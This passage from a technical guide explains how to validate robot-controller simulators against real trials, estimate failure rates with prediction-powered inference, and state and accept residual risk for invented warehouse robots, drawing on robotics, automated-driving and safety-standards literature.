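If the owner permits drops in 0.5% of transfers, all three controllers pass in simulation and all three fail in the warehouse.

### Checking a simulator against the robot

Testers validate a simulator with paired trials, running the same controller from the same starting position with the same load, once on the robot and once in simulation. Exact pairing is difficult because a difference of a few millimetres can change the outcome. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used the same random seed on the robot and in simulation because their policies choose movements partly at random. For each real starting position, they also averaged the results from 20 simulated starting positions within a surrounding square two centimetres wide.

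Researchers usually report the correlation between real and simulated success rates across several policies. Many add a ranking error called the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × Vᵢⱼ )

Here Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and Vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Swapping policies that succeed 90% and 60% of the time adds much more to the error than swapping policies at 90% and 88%. The simulator in the table has a correlation of 1 and a ranking error of 0, but neither score shows whether its success rates match the real ones. An approver who needs a rate therefore also has to see the differences between the real and simulated rates.

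Testers should also repeat some of the real trials to measure how consistent the robot's results are. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) included a similar check when comparing seven world models, which are simulators learned from video, with its main reference, a conventional simulator. Running five policies twice in the conventional simulator gave success rates with an average correlation of 0.942, so even an ideal copy would probably score below 1. The best world model's correlation with the reference was 0.597.

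A good average can hide large errors in particular conditions. Zhang and colleagues picked pairs of similar conditions in which a policy succeeded much less often in one than in the other, then checked whether each world model identified the worse condition. Ctrl-World was right for 75.8% of the pairs that differed in object size but only 35.9% of those that differed in orientation. GE-Sim did better on orientation than on size. For the warehouse, an approver would want separate comparisons for heavy totes, dim aisles and crouching people.

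Simulated contact needs a separate check. Abuelsamen explains that the equations of motion change whenever two bodies touch or separate, and that simulators solve them approximately, so bodies that should only touch can overlap. The contact stiffness set in the simulator affects both the depth of the overlap and the force. In the approximate formula for a brief collision, force grows with the square root of stiffness. If a simulated surface had a quarter of the real stiffness, a 200-newton impact would therefore come out as 100 newtons, below the 150-newton limit used earlier. Testers can check for this error by driving the real and simulated arms into a force gauge at several speeds.

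For sensing, they can show the controller recorded camera images and simulated images of the same scenes, and compare the commands it gives for each. They also need to compare delays and noise. Badithela and colleagues adjusted the simulated lighting until their policy performed as well as possible. This was reasonable because they later corrected the simulator's average error, but a supplier who did the same without a correction would be choosing the lighting that makes the product look best.

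Human behaviour is probably the weakest part of the simulation. A scripted worker walks down the aisle at a steady speed, while a real one may crouch to tie a shoelace or reach past the arm to catch a falling tote. Testers can compare simulated movements with recordings from the aisles, such as how fast people approach and how often they bend down. Recordings made before the robots arrive will be only partly useful, since people may stand closer once they are used to the robots.

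### Prediction-powered inference

Testers can sometimes get a useful estimate from a biased simulator by measuring the bias. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method that combines many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements. Badithela and colleagues apply it to robots, using simulated trials as the predictions. PPI could estimate the rate of dropped totes in the invented warehouse as follows.

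1. The testers run 10,000 simulated transfers, and the robot drops the tote in 5% of them.
2. They draw another 200 transfers at random from the same range of conditions and run each one both on the real robot and in simulation. The real robot drops 12 totes (6%) and the simulated one drops 8 (4%).
3. They estimate the simulator's error. It understates the drop rate by 2 percentage points.
4. They add this error to the large simulated average, which gives 5% + 2% = 7%.
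5. They widen the interval to account for having measured the error in only 200 pairs.

The estimator is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − f(X̃ᵢ))

The left-hand sum covers the N unpaired simulated trials, and the right-hand sum covers the n pairs. Yᵢ is the real result of trial i, and f(X̃ᵢ) is the simulated result of the same trial. The average difference between them, called the rectifier, removes the simulator's bias.

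The width of the interval depends on how often the two results disagree in individual pairs. Suppose both robots dropped the tote in 7 pairs, only the real one in 5, and only the simulated one in 1. The variance of the differences is then about 0.030. The standard error is

√( Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n ) = √( 0.0475/10,000 + 0.0296/200 ) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

An approximate 95% interval is 7% ± 2.4 points. The 200 real trials alone would give 6% ± 3.3 points, and the testers would need about 370 real trials to match the narrower interval.

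This normal approximation is too optimistic when failures are few. Badithela and colleagues use a stricter method whose intervals are valid for any number of trials, but their savings are smaller. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from one photograph. A robot arm tried to pick up and place every object from several starting positions, and they scored its progress from 0 to 1. More than 2,100 other digital objects were available for the unpaired simulations.

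One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. In repeated draws of 60 objects from the real collection, its average score was 0.246 on the robot and 0.188 in simulation, a difference of 0.058. It scored 0.174 on 700 extra simulated objects, and adding the difference gives a corrected estimate of 0.232. The simulations reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.160. The method reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over 25% for this policy and by over 20% for the more general policy π0.

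The guarantee requires the extra simulated trials to come from the same distribution as the real ones, which is doubtful here. In simulation, π0 averaged 0.820 on the objects used in the real trials but 0.772 on the extra objects, which may have been harder. This difference pulls the corrected estimate down to 0.777, although the robot scored 0.825 in the real trials. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching digital models exists. In the warehouse, testers would have to draw loads, lighting and positions of people in the same proportions for the real and simulated trials.

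*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method that combines simulated and real results and remains valid whenever the trials end, so testers can stop early.

### When the correction gains little

PPI helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. The variance of the differences is

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 × Cov(Y, f)

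If real and simulated results vary equally, their correlation must exceed 0.5 for the simulations to improve the estimate. In the tote example, suppose both robots had dropped the tote in only 1 pair, the real robot alone in 11, and the simulated robot alone in 7. The average error would still be 2 points, but the interval would be ± 4.2 points. The testers would get a better estimate from the 200 real trials alone.

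When Badithela and colleagues tested π0 from easier starting positions, it scored 0.983 on the real robot, and the correlation between paired real and simulated results was about −0.05. The differences within pairs had twice the variance of the real scores, so adding simulations did not narrow the interval. This is discouraging for safety work, because a controller fit for approval should rarely fail, which leaves few failures for the simulator to predict.

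The problem is worst when the event never occurs in the real trials. Suppose 3,000 real exposed transfers and their simulated counterparts all produce no harmful contact. Every difference is zero, so the normal approximation gives a zero-width interval for the simulator's error. But the real robot could still make a harmful contact that the simulator misses in up to 1 of every 1,000 exposed transfers, the usual bound for 3,000 clean trials. The real trials alone support that bound, and a million more simulated transfers would not improve it.

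In importance sampling, testers can oversample dangerous conditions to see more failures, then weight the results, as in the earlier estimate of a field failure rate. Unequal weights make the trials less informative, and the effective number of trials is (ΣW)² ÷ ΣW², where W is each trial's weight. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports about 120,000 weighted simulated trials for each completed test configuration of a robot. A separate test on a real robot had 50 weighted trials, equivalent to about 12 unweighted trials by this measure.

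### World models as test environments

Building a simulated warehouse by hand requires modelling every shelf, tote and lamp. A world model avoids much of this work by predicting the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands. The controller chooses its next movement from the predicted images, and this cycle repeats until the trial ends.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 to evaluate robot policies in simulation. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 physical trials. The simulator ranked the versions well, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

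They then edited the starting images to add toys, coloured cloths or unfamiliar objects, and recreated those scenes on a real table. For the best version, the system correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce performance the most and extra toys the least. The correlation with the real results was 0.86, though across only a handful of conditions.

The same system also found dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot reached for it and touched a person's hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers reproduced both with physical props. These are good examples of finding failures in simulation, but the paper does not report how many predicted dangers did not occur on the real robot.

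This evidence has serious limits. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else. Each trial lasted eight seconds, but the invented robots average 72 seconds per transfer. The video also doesn't show how hard the gripper presses on a hand.

Some newer world models predict touch as well as images. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) reports that adding recordings of human touch to the robot data raised the average correlation with real scores from 0.646 to 0.844. In *ViTacWorld* (2026), the model understated success by 9 percentage points on average, and by 26 in the worst case, across 600 pairs of real and imagined trials. The paper presents these results as support for comparing versions of a policy, but not as exact success rates.

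The predictions in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) were closer to reality, differing from real success rates by 2.41 percentage points on average. That is impressive for choosing between policies, but an error of that size in the predicted rate of harmful contacts would amount to about 960 people struck too hard in the warehouse each year.

World models can understate or overstate success. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found, like the Veo study, that general pretrained models tend to understate it. *DreamTrue* (2026), however, found that its baseline often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. Further training reduced the average error, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.92 to 7.08 points. A model may lose track of an object during a good grasp and show a false recovery after a bad one. Together, these errors would make good and bad policies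 look more alike than they are.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar flattening near the failure boundary. In 95.2% of comparisons on one benchmark, the world model understated how much success changed between two nearby conditions. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points. The researchers checked only the two chosen conditions, so a model could also do badly by placing the boundary a few degrees away. Either error could lead an approver to set a limit in the wrong place.

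In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven video models using 324,000 short simulated segments joined into longer trials. They concluded that a model's usefulness as a test environment depends mainly on how faithfully it follows the robot's commands over a long trial, and less on how realistic it looks for a few seconds.

### When the simulator shares the policy's blind spots

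A world model and a policy often both learn from recordings of skilled operators completing tasks. These recordings contain few dropped objects, so the policy may grip a tote too loosely, and the world model may show the tote staying in the gripper anyway.

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this "optimism bias". They altered successful commands so that the robot should fail, for example by weakening its grip or opening the gripper too early, and counted how often the world model still showed success. The bias was widespread across the 12 model configurations they tested, and larger models did not reliably follow commands better. They trace the problem to training data dominated by successes.

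More simulated trials can't reveal a shared blind spot, and a small set of real trials may miss it too. Suppose the person is crouching in 5% of exposed transfers, the controller strikes 1 in 10 crouching people, and the world model never shows these strikes. A million simulated transfers would contain no such contact. A random set of 60 paired trials would include about three with a crouching dummy, and there is a 74% chance that none of the 60 would produce a harmful contact.

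An automated judge can add further error. *RoboWorld* (2026) used GPT-4o to score simulated videos, and the model sometimes gave success or near-success scores when the scene had hardly changed. People should therefore check a sample of the scores, including some from trials scored as successful.

Simulation results are weaker evidence when the controller was trained in the same simulator used to test it. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns that such a controller can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If a simulated tote sticks to the gripper whenever the two overlap, the controller may learn to press into totes instead of grasping them, which would raise its score in simulation but make the real robot perform worse.

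Testers can look for shared blind spots by replaying the commands from real failures in the simulator. If the robot dropped a tote in the test hall and the simulator shows a clean delivery from the same start, the simulator has failed the check. Testers can also run the trials in a second simulator built differently, such as one based on physical equations, and investigate any disagreement. Two simulators can still share an omission, so the real trials should include people, loads and faults that are rare in the training data.

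### What a gate should demand in writing

The UN's new rules for automated driving require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible. A robot supplier could meet a similar demand with a short validation report that answers these questions:

- Does the supplier use the simulator to find failures, rank versions or estimate a rate, and which claim in the evidence file depends on it?
- Which simulator version and robot configuration did the testers use, and which loads, places and movements did they validate?
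- How did they choose the paired trials, how many did they run, and what happened in each one, including those they discarded?
- How large are the errors in each important condition, and how much do repeated real trials differ?
- What evidence supports the contact forces, the camera images and delays, and the behaviour of simulated people?
- Which data did the simulator and the controller both learn from, and did the controller train inside this simulator?
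- Who or what scored the trials, and how often did that judge disagree with people or force sensors?
- Which real failures did the simulator fail to reproduce?
- If the supplier estimates a rate, what is the interval after correction, and what is the bound from the real trials alone?

The supplier should also name the changes that would require a new comparison, such as a different gripper or retrained weights. An approver who doesn't get satisfactory answers can still use the simulator to look for failures, because engineers can check each one on the real robot. The approver should then disregard the simulator's success rates and failure-free runs when making the decision.

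## How residual risk is calculated, stated and accepted

A residual-risk statement is a one-page summary of how much risk remains, with references to the evidence. Without it, an approver has to work out the remaining risk from the trial records, fault tests and simulator reports, which may be too long to make it obvious. *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (Loba, Graubohm and Maurer, 2024) describes how the German research project UNICARagil decided whether its four self-driving prototypes could drive in front of the public in May 2023, three of them with passengers. The release documents came to about 700 pages per vehicle.

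### What a statement contains

UNICARagil's developers had to disclose each component's known limits, the hazards that arise only when components work together, and the protective measures and fallbacks. A residual-risk statement needs several more parts before other people can check it.

| Part | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Configuration and ODD | Somebody applies the figure to a new gripper or a wet floor |
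| Hazard and people exposed | Readers assume that the figure covers falling totes, or visitors |
| Severity | A bruise and a fractured skull count the same |
| Rate and its upper bound | Readers mistake a lucky run of trials for the true rate |
| Assumptions | Nobody notices when one of them stops being true |
| What the testers left out | Readers assume that the robot passed |
| Protective measures relied on | Someone moves a scanner without knowing that the figure depends on it |
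| Expiry | The owner relies on figures from before the joints wore out |
| Who accepted the risk | After an injury, everyone says that somebody else did |

The list of hazards should also include those that don't come from the controller. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) divides the hazards of Waymo's service into those from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its day-to-day operation. In the invented warehouse, the equivalents could be a failed brake, an arm that swings at someone, and a worker who restarts a robot while a colleague is reaching into it.

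The statement should avoid the word "safe". Nolte and colleagues point out that engineers use it to mean the risk is low enough to tolerate, whereas a dictionary may define it as not being at risk at all. A worker who reads "the robot is safe" may therefore think the owner promised more than the engineers meant.

### What the standards ask for

Four texts show how differently the rules treat residual risk: ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machines; ISO 14971, its equivalent for medical devices; ISO 21448, which covers car functions that work as built but not well enough for the situation; and the EU's Machinery Regulation.

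| Text | What the manufacturer evaluates | Who learns about the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Whether design changes and then guards have reduced each risk enough | Users, through instructions and warnings |
| ISO 14971 | Each remaining risk, then all of them together, against criteria set in advance | Users, if the remaining risk is significant |
| ISO 21448 | Whether the evidence meets the acceptance criteria | Mainly the people who decide on the release |
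| Machinery Regulation | The probability and severity of injury from each hazard | Users, through the instructions |

A robot company could usefully borrow the medical standard's final step, which is to judge all the remaining risks together. If a robot has 20 hazards and each injures one person every two years, a reviewer who considers them one at a time may accept them all, even though together they injure ten people a year.

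ISO 21448 distinguishes acceptance criteria from validation targets, and Favarò and colleagues adopt the distinction. An acceptance criterion expresses the level of risk that is not unreasonable, and a validation target is the value developers use to argue that they have met the criterion. In the warehouse, the criterion might be at most one harmful contact a year, and the target might be 120,000 exposed transfers in trials without a harmful contact.

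None of the four texts requires a numerical rate with a confidence bound. Users who read "A risk of contact with the moving arm remains" in a manual would learn about the hazard but not whether to expect one injury a year or fifty. Salem and colleagues similarly complain that ISO 26262, the standard for failures of car electronics, neither sets an acceptable level of risk nor quantifies how much each measure must contribute. They quote a more demanding clause from UL 4600, which calls for both a probability and a confidence for the whole chain of causes.

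### A ceiling from three sets of trials

In the warehouse tests of exposed transfers, the robot made no harmful contacts in 3,000 trials under nominal conditions, 1 in 300 trials under degraded conditions, and 6 in 300 trials under near-boundary conditions. The owner expects these conditions to make up 95%, 4% and 1% of exposed transfers, respectively.

The testers chose the near-boundary trials at random within that band, because trials from a search for failures would not give a usable rate. For the same reason, the degraded trials need to include faults in roughly the same proportions as they occur in service.

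Each result needs an upper bound, calculated as for a single set of trials but at a higher confidence level. A 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with three such bounds, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 15%. The testers therefore divide the permitted 5% error by three and calculate each bound at 98.33% confidence. This gives at least 95% confidence that all three bounds hold.

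| Conditions | Observed rate | Upper bound | Share of exposed transfers | Harmful contacts a year at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 | 0.136% | 95% | 52 |
| Degraded | 0.33% | 2.00% | 4% | 32 |
| Near-boundary | 2.00% | 4.52% | 1% | 18 |

The combined bound is the sum of each share multiplied by its bound:

0.95 × 0.136% + 0.04 × 2.00% + 0.01 × 4.52% ≈ 0.25% per exposed transfer

At 40,000 exposed transfers a year, this is about 100 harmful contacts.

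That figure is an upper bound that is unlikely to be reached, because the true rates in all three conditions would have to be at their upper bounds at the same time. The observed rates, weighted in the same way, give about 13 harmful contacts a year. This is a better estimate, but it is a poor guarantee because it assumes that no harmful contacts ever occur under nominal conditions.

About half the ceiling comes from nominal conditions, where the testers saw no harmful contact. If they ran 12,000 clean nominal trials instead of 3,000, that part would fall from 52 to 13 and the total to about 63. More nominal trials alone could not bring the total below 50, because the other two groups contribute that much. To lower it further, the testers would have to run more trials in those two groups, or the developer would have to improve the controller.

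The shares are assumptions too, and the confidence level does not cover errors in them. Suppose heavy totes and dim aisles are more common than the owner thought, so that 5% of exposed transfers are near-boundary and 91% are nominal. With the same robot and trials, the ceiling rises to about 172 a year and the estimate from the observed rates rises to 45. The owner can check tote weights and lighting before the robots arrive, but can't yet know how often the robots' cameras will freeze in this building. A cautious approver would use the highest plausible shares for the two riskier conditions.

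The unit also affects how large the risk looks. A ceiling of 100 harmful contacts a year can be stated as 0.25% of exposed transfers, one contact per 400 robot-hours, or 0.005% of all transfers. A supplier would prefer the last figure, which is lower because it includes nearly two million transfers with no one within reach. The statement should give the rate per exposed transfer so that others can compare it with the trials, and the yearly total so that they can see what it means for the staff.

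### A model statement

This is how the owner might state the risk of being struck by the arm in the invented warehouse:

> This statement covers controller 1.0 on the 20 listed robots, moving totes of up to 15 kg in aisles 1–6. The arm can strike staff or visitors, causing bruises or fractures. At 95% confidence, harmful contacts occur in no more than about 0.25% of exposed transfers, or about 100 a year at full scale. At the observed rates, there would be about 13 a year. We assume that 95% of exposed transfers are nominal, 4% degraded and 1% near-boundary, and that test dummies represent people. We did not test running people or simultaneous faults. We rely on the scanner and protective stop. This statement expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the weights, gripper or layout change. The site director accepts this risk (name, signature, date). Staff representatives' objections are attached.

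Few directors would sign this statement, because even the observed rates imply that the robots will strike someone too hard about once a month. The statement is useful because the same directors might well have approved a report that the robots completed 99.8% of their trials without harmful contact, which is also true (7 harmful contacts in 3,600 trials). Limits on where and how the robots work could lower the risk.

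If the testers have force readings, they should state separate rates for bruises and fractures, because thirteen fractures a year would be much worse than thirteen bruises.

### Risk matrices, "no known issues" and warnings

Many companies use a risk matrix instead of a rate. The matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity, usually coloured green, yellow and red. Suppose the warehouse's matrix uses "rare" for less than one event a year, "occasional" for one to ten, and "frequent" for more than ten.

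| Figure entered | Harmful contacts a year | Label |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, observed rates | 0.7 | Rare |
| One robot, upper bound | 5 | Occasional |
| Whole fleet, observed rates | 13 | Frequent |
| Whole fleet, upper bound | 100 | Frequent |

A team can enter the observed rate for just one robot to get a green cell in the risk matrix. Even an honest team loses information, because the matrix gives 13 and 100 contacts a year the same label. It also doesn't show whether a rate is based on three million trials or twenty.

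Matrices and similar scales are more useful for deciding what to work on first. UNICARagil's safety engineers graded hazardous situations from 0 to 4 by severity, exposure and how easily someone could control them, and used the grades to set development priorities. Loba and colleagues attached no permissible failure rates to the grades, so the grades did not measure residual risk.

"No known issues" is an even weaker substitute, because a team can truthfully write it without running any trials or without checking what happens when people crouch. "No harmful contact in 3,000 trials with a standing dummy" shows what the team tested. The team should also list faults that it found and decided not to fix, because these tend to disappear from the "known issues" once somebody closes the ticket.

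ISO 12100 and the Machinery Regulation both put warnings last, for risks that remain after safer design and protective devices. Staff can't follow a sign to stay two metres from the robot in an aisle 1.5 metres wide. Even in a wider aisle, the sign reduces the risk only as far as people obey it, and someone carrying a heavy box at the end of a shift may not. An approver should ask for evidence of the risk reduction credited to the sign, as for any other measure.

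Warnings can also shift blame. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement that protects a technical system from blame at the expense of the nearest person. Its example is the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018. The safety driver was not watching the road, but the software also had tracking defects, and Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking. The driver received supervised probation after a plea deal, while the company settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charge. A warehouse that lists "staff will keep clear" as a protective measure puts its workers in a position similar to the safety driver's.

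### Yardsticks for acceptance

Someone must still decide whether 13 or 100 harmful contacts a year is acceptable. In Britain, the usual test is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An employer must take a protective measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose padding on the arms would cost €10,000 a year and halve the number of harmful contacts. It would prevent nearly seven contacts a year at the observed rates, for €1,500 each, or 50 a year at the ceiling, for €200 each. Either cost would be hard to call grossly disproportionate, so the owner should fit the padding even if the risk already looked tolerable.

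The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, also uses rough figures for a person's yearly risk of death. It treats 1 in 1,000 as the tolerable limit for workers, and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Below about 1 in a million, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable. A risk between the limit and about 1 in a million is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

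To apply these figures, the warehouse owner needs to know how many people share the risk and what fraction of harmful contacts are fatal. Suppose 50 people share the risk equally and 1 in 10,000 harmful contacts is fatal. At the ceiling of 100 contacts a year, one death is expected every 100 years, so each person's annual risk of death is 1 in 5,000. This is within the limit for workers but twice the limit for the public, so a regular visitor with the same exposure would face an intolerable risk.

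At the ceiling in this example, the arm could strike each worker too hard twice a year and the risk of death would still be within the limit. An owner therefore needs a separate limit for serious injuries.

A *positive risk balance* compares the machine's risk with that of the people it replaces. Koopman and Widen trace the term to a German government ethics commission, which wrote in 2017 that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. They cite very different views on how much safer the cars should be. One well-known report popularised the idea that cars 10% safer than human drivers should go on the road. A survey-based study suggested that people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe, but would broadly accept only those a hundred times as safe.

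The comparison also needs a fair human baseline. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A self-driving car that keeps to the safest roads could therefore look much safer than the average driver without driving any better. In a warehouse, the baseline would have to come from people moving similar totes in similar aisles. Even then, the injuries would differ, because carrying totes all day causes back injuries, while robots injure people by colliding with them.

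Koopman and Widen describe another problem, which they call a *risk subsidy*. Suppose the warehouse owner installs brighter lights and wider aisles along with the robots, and injuries fall by 30%. If the lights and aisles alone would have cut injuries by 50%, the robots have made the building more dangerous than it would have been without them. The owner should compare the robots with people working in the improved building.

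Automated driving also uses the test of *absence of unreasonable risk*. Unreasonable risk is usually defined, in words Favarò and colleagues quote from ISO 26262, as risk that is unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Under American rules, the factors include how useful the product is, how severe and likely the harm is, and whether a better design was feasible. With this test, reviewers can identify some problems that a rate doesn't show. If a cheap lamp would have prevented all six near-boundary contacts, it is unreasonable to leave that risk in place, however good the total is.

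The drawback is that nobody can calculate what is unreasonable. American car regulators also mostly apply the test after the fact. According to Koopman and Widen, they usually order a recall for a particular dangerous feature, often after many complaints. An approver has to decide before anyone has complained, so must turn "unreasonable" into limits that the testers can check.

### One net figure or several

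Koopman and Widen argue that a lower total of deaths or injuries is necessary but not enough. In their example, self-driving cars halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept those cars.

A less extreme version could easily happen in a warehouse. These figures are made up.

| Group | Injuries a year before the robots | Injuries a year with the robots |
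|---|---|---|
| Staff who carried totes | 30 | 5 |
| Cleaners | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 31 | 11 |

The total falls by nearly two-thirds, but cleaners get hurt six times as often, perhaps because they crouch and the scanner misses them. Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer. They cite a European Commission report recommending that no category of road user face more risk than before, even if total risk falls.

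Their second objection is that a good overall record does not excuse behaviour that would be negligent in a person. Courts judge the particular case, and someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". It is unacceptable for a robot to drive through a closed barrier and hit someone, even if its overall record is better than human staff's. Koopman and Widen would also count collisions for which the machine was not to blame. In the warehouse, these would include collisions where a worker walks into a robot because it stopped without warning.

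The net figure is also least reliable when an approver needs it. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each, far short of the 275 million miles without a death in RAND's calculation. One faulty software update could also affect every vehicle at once, and a forecast that assumes failures are independent would miss this. The 20 warehouse robots have the same problem because they share a controller.

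Judgement without numbers is hard to check. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently during planning. Koopman and Widen's own criteria include "vanishingly small" instances of negligent driving. Two companies could both claim to meet that standard even if one ran a hundred times as many red lights as the other.

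But people can also misuse numbers. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers worried that its seals would not hold in cold weather, while managers relied on precise risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that using numbers well can sharpen people's judgement, but using them carelessly can suppress it.

Much of this disagreement is about what to count. In a reply to Koopman and Widen, Nolte and colleagues argue that existing definitions of risk already leave room for harms beyond physical injury, such as breaking the law. An approver can therefore use several figures instead of one. For the warehouse, these could be separate injury rates for staff, cleaners and visitors, and a count of forbidden acts such as driving through a closed barrier. A good result on one would not offset a bad result on another. This takes more trials, because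 each group needs its own bound, but it would reveal the cleaners' injuries.

### Doubt about the argument

The 95% in the model statement accounts only for chance variation in the trial results. The argument behind the risk estimate could still be wrong, for example because people behave differently from dummies. This possibility is called *residual doubt*, and it is distinct from residual risk, which is the harm the robot may still do to people.

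In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a safety case. Under their method, Assurance 2.0, a team examines the reasons to believe the argument, the reasons it might fail, and the remaining doubts. A specific reason it might fail is called a *defeater*. The team can refute a defeater, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it openly as a residual doubt.

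*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) summarises three kinds of doubt and adds a fourth, contextual doubt, which concerns the conditions in which the system will operate.

| Kind of doubt | What may be wrong | In the invented warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | The conclusion does not follow | The argument covers each aisle but not the crossings between them |
| Evidential | The evidence is too weak or unreliable | The force sensors may miss blows to the hand |
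| Interior | A logically valid step does not hold in this use | Stopping distances from a dry test hall stand in for a wet loading bay |
| Contextual | The world differs from the assumptions | Staff start taking a short cut through the robots' aisles |

The team then has to decide which doubts it can leave unresolved. Bloomfield and Rushby would not allow any doubt that exceeds the agreed threshold on its own. They would allow smaller doubts if there are few enough of them, and trivial ones in any number. In the warehouse, one trial video in which nobody can tell whether the arm touched the dummy may be acceptable, but a hundred would not be.

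Some teams count defeaters instead. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score of defeaters resolved out of the total, such as 18 out of 20. The score is easy to track, but it does not show whether the two unresolved defeaters concern the colour of a warning light or the main brake. A team can also raise the score by adding ten easy defeaters and resolving them all.

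Reviewers can put rough numbers on the doubts. Suppose the warehouse reviewers are 95% confident in the shares of use, 90% confident that the dummies represent people well enough, and 98% confident in the force sensors. The ceiling depends on all three. Their doubts add up to 5% + 10% + 2% = 17%, and the 5% error allowed for the trials brings the total to 22%. The reviewers can therefore be at least 78% confident that the ceiling holds, rather than 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this method too pessimistic for most arguments, but it gives a robust lower limit on confidence when every part has to be true.

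A 17% chance that the argument is wrong can matter more than the measured rate. Suppose the warehouse can expect about 13 harmful contacts a year if the argument is right, and the reviewers expect 400 if it is wrong. The average is then 0.83 × 13 + 0.17 × 400, or about 79 a year, and 68 of those come from the chance that the argument is wrong. More trials with the same dummies would not help. It would be better to find out whether the dummies are realistic.

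Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example from software testing. In their model, the method for judging test results is unreliable, and an incorrect program has a 33% chance of passing. If the team goes ahead only when the specification is clear enough to test well, the chance falls to 13%. They say they made up the probabilities, so the example shows only how unreliable judging can undermine a test. The reviewers' percentages in the warehouse example are also opinions. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore check the logic first and then use numbers, mainly to find the weakest parts of the argument.

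### Accepting risk for other people

The person who signs the statement is seldom the person the robot arm might hit. In the UNICARagil project, an internal release committee judged the residual risk. An outside certification agency reviewed the work and recommended for or against release, but Loba and colleagues warn that a committee should not rely on that recommendation alone. They also acknowledge that the people deciding on a release still need a way to tell when the remaining risk is tolerable, and they call for a debate about it. A company's committee can apply a definition of "unreasonable" risk, but it is not well placed to create one if the definition depends on society's moral concepts.

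The warehouse owner has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, because the owner has authority over the building and a legal duty to the people in it. But the owner receives most of the savings from the robots, while the staff face most of the danger. Some workers may gladly accept a small risk of being hit in exchange for no longer lifting totes all day. Their agreement means little, however, if they would lose their shifts for refusing or haven't been shown the risk figures.

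Visitors and delivery drivers have even less say. They usually do not know about the risk, and they gain nothing from the robots. Koopman and Widen report that the German ethics commission, considering a related problem, held that a car in an unavoidable crash should not shift harm onto people who do not directly benefit from the automation. The HSE's limit for the public, which is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, also protects people who have not chosen the risk.

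In a practical arrangement, the owner would show the statement to everyone who regularly works in the aisles, in language they understand, before anyone signs it. Their representatives could question the testers and attach objections, and any worker could ask for work away from the robots without losing pay. The release would not need everyone's consent, so one worker's objection would not necessarily stop it, but the owner would have to answer the objection in writing, as with one from the safety engineer.

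The owner cannot ask every delivery driver in advance to accept the risk, so the owner should either calculate the risk to visitors separately and hold it to the stricter limit, or keep visitors out of the aisles while the robots are moving.

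## Restrictions used when the evidence is partial

The residual-risk statement for the invented warehouse at full scale allows for about 100 harmful contacts a year, which is far too many to approve. The evidence might still support a narrower use of the same robots. The approver can limit what the robots carry, how fast they move, who may be near them and who watches them, and relax those limits as better evidence arrives.

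### Four kinds of restriction

A restriction can reduce the probability that something goes wrong, the severity of the harm, people's exposure to it, or the time it takes to recover.

| What it changes | Restriction | Evidence gap it covers | How the owner enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Totes of at most 10 kg, in bright aisles only | Few trials near the edge of the ODD | A scale and a light sensor block the transfer | The scale reads too low |
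| Severity | The arm moves at half speed | Nobody knows how often it will hit someone | A safety-rated speed limit | The arm traps a hand against a shelf |
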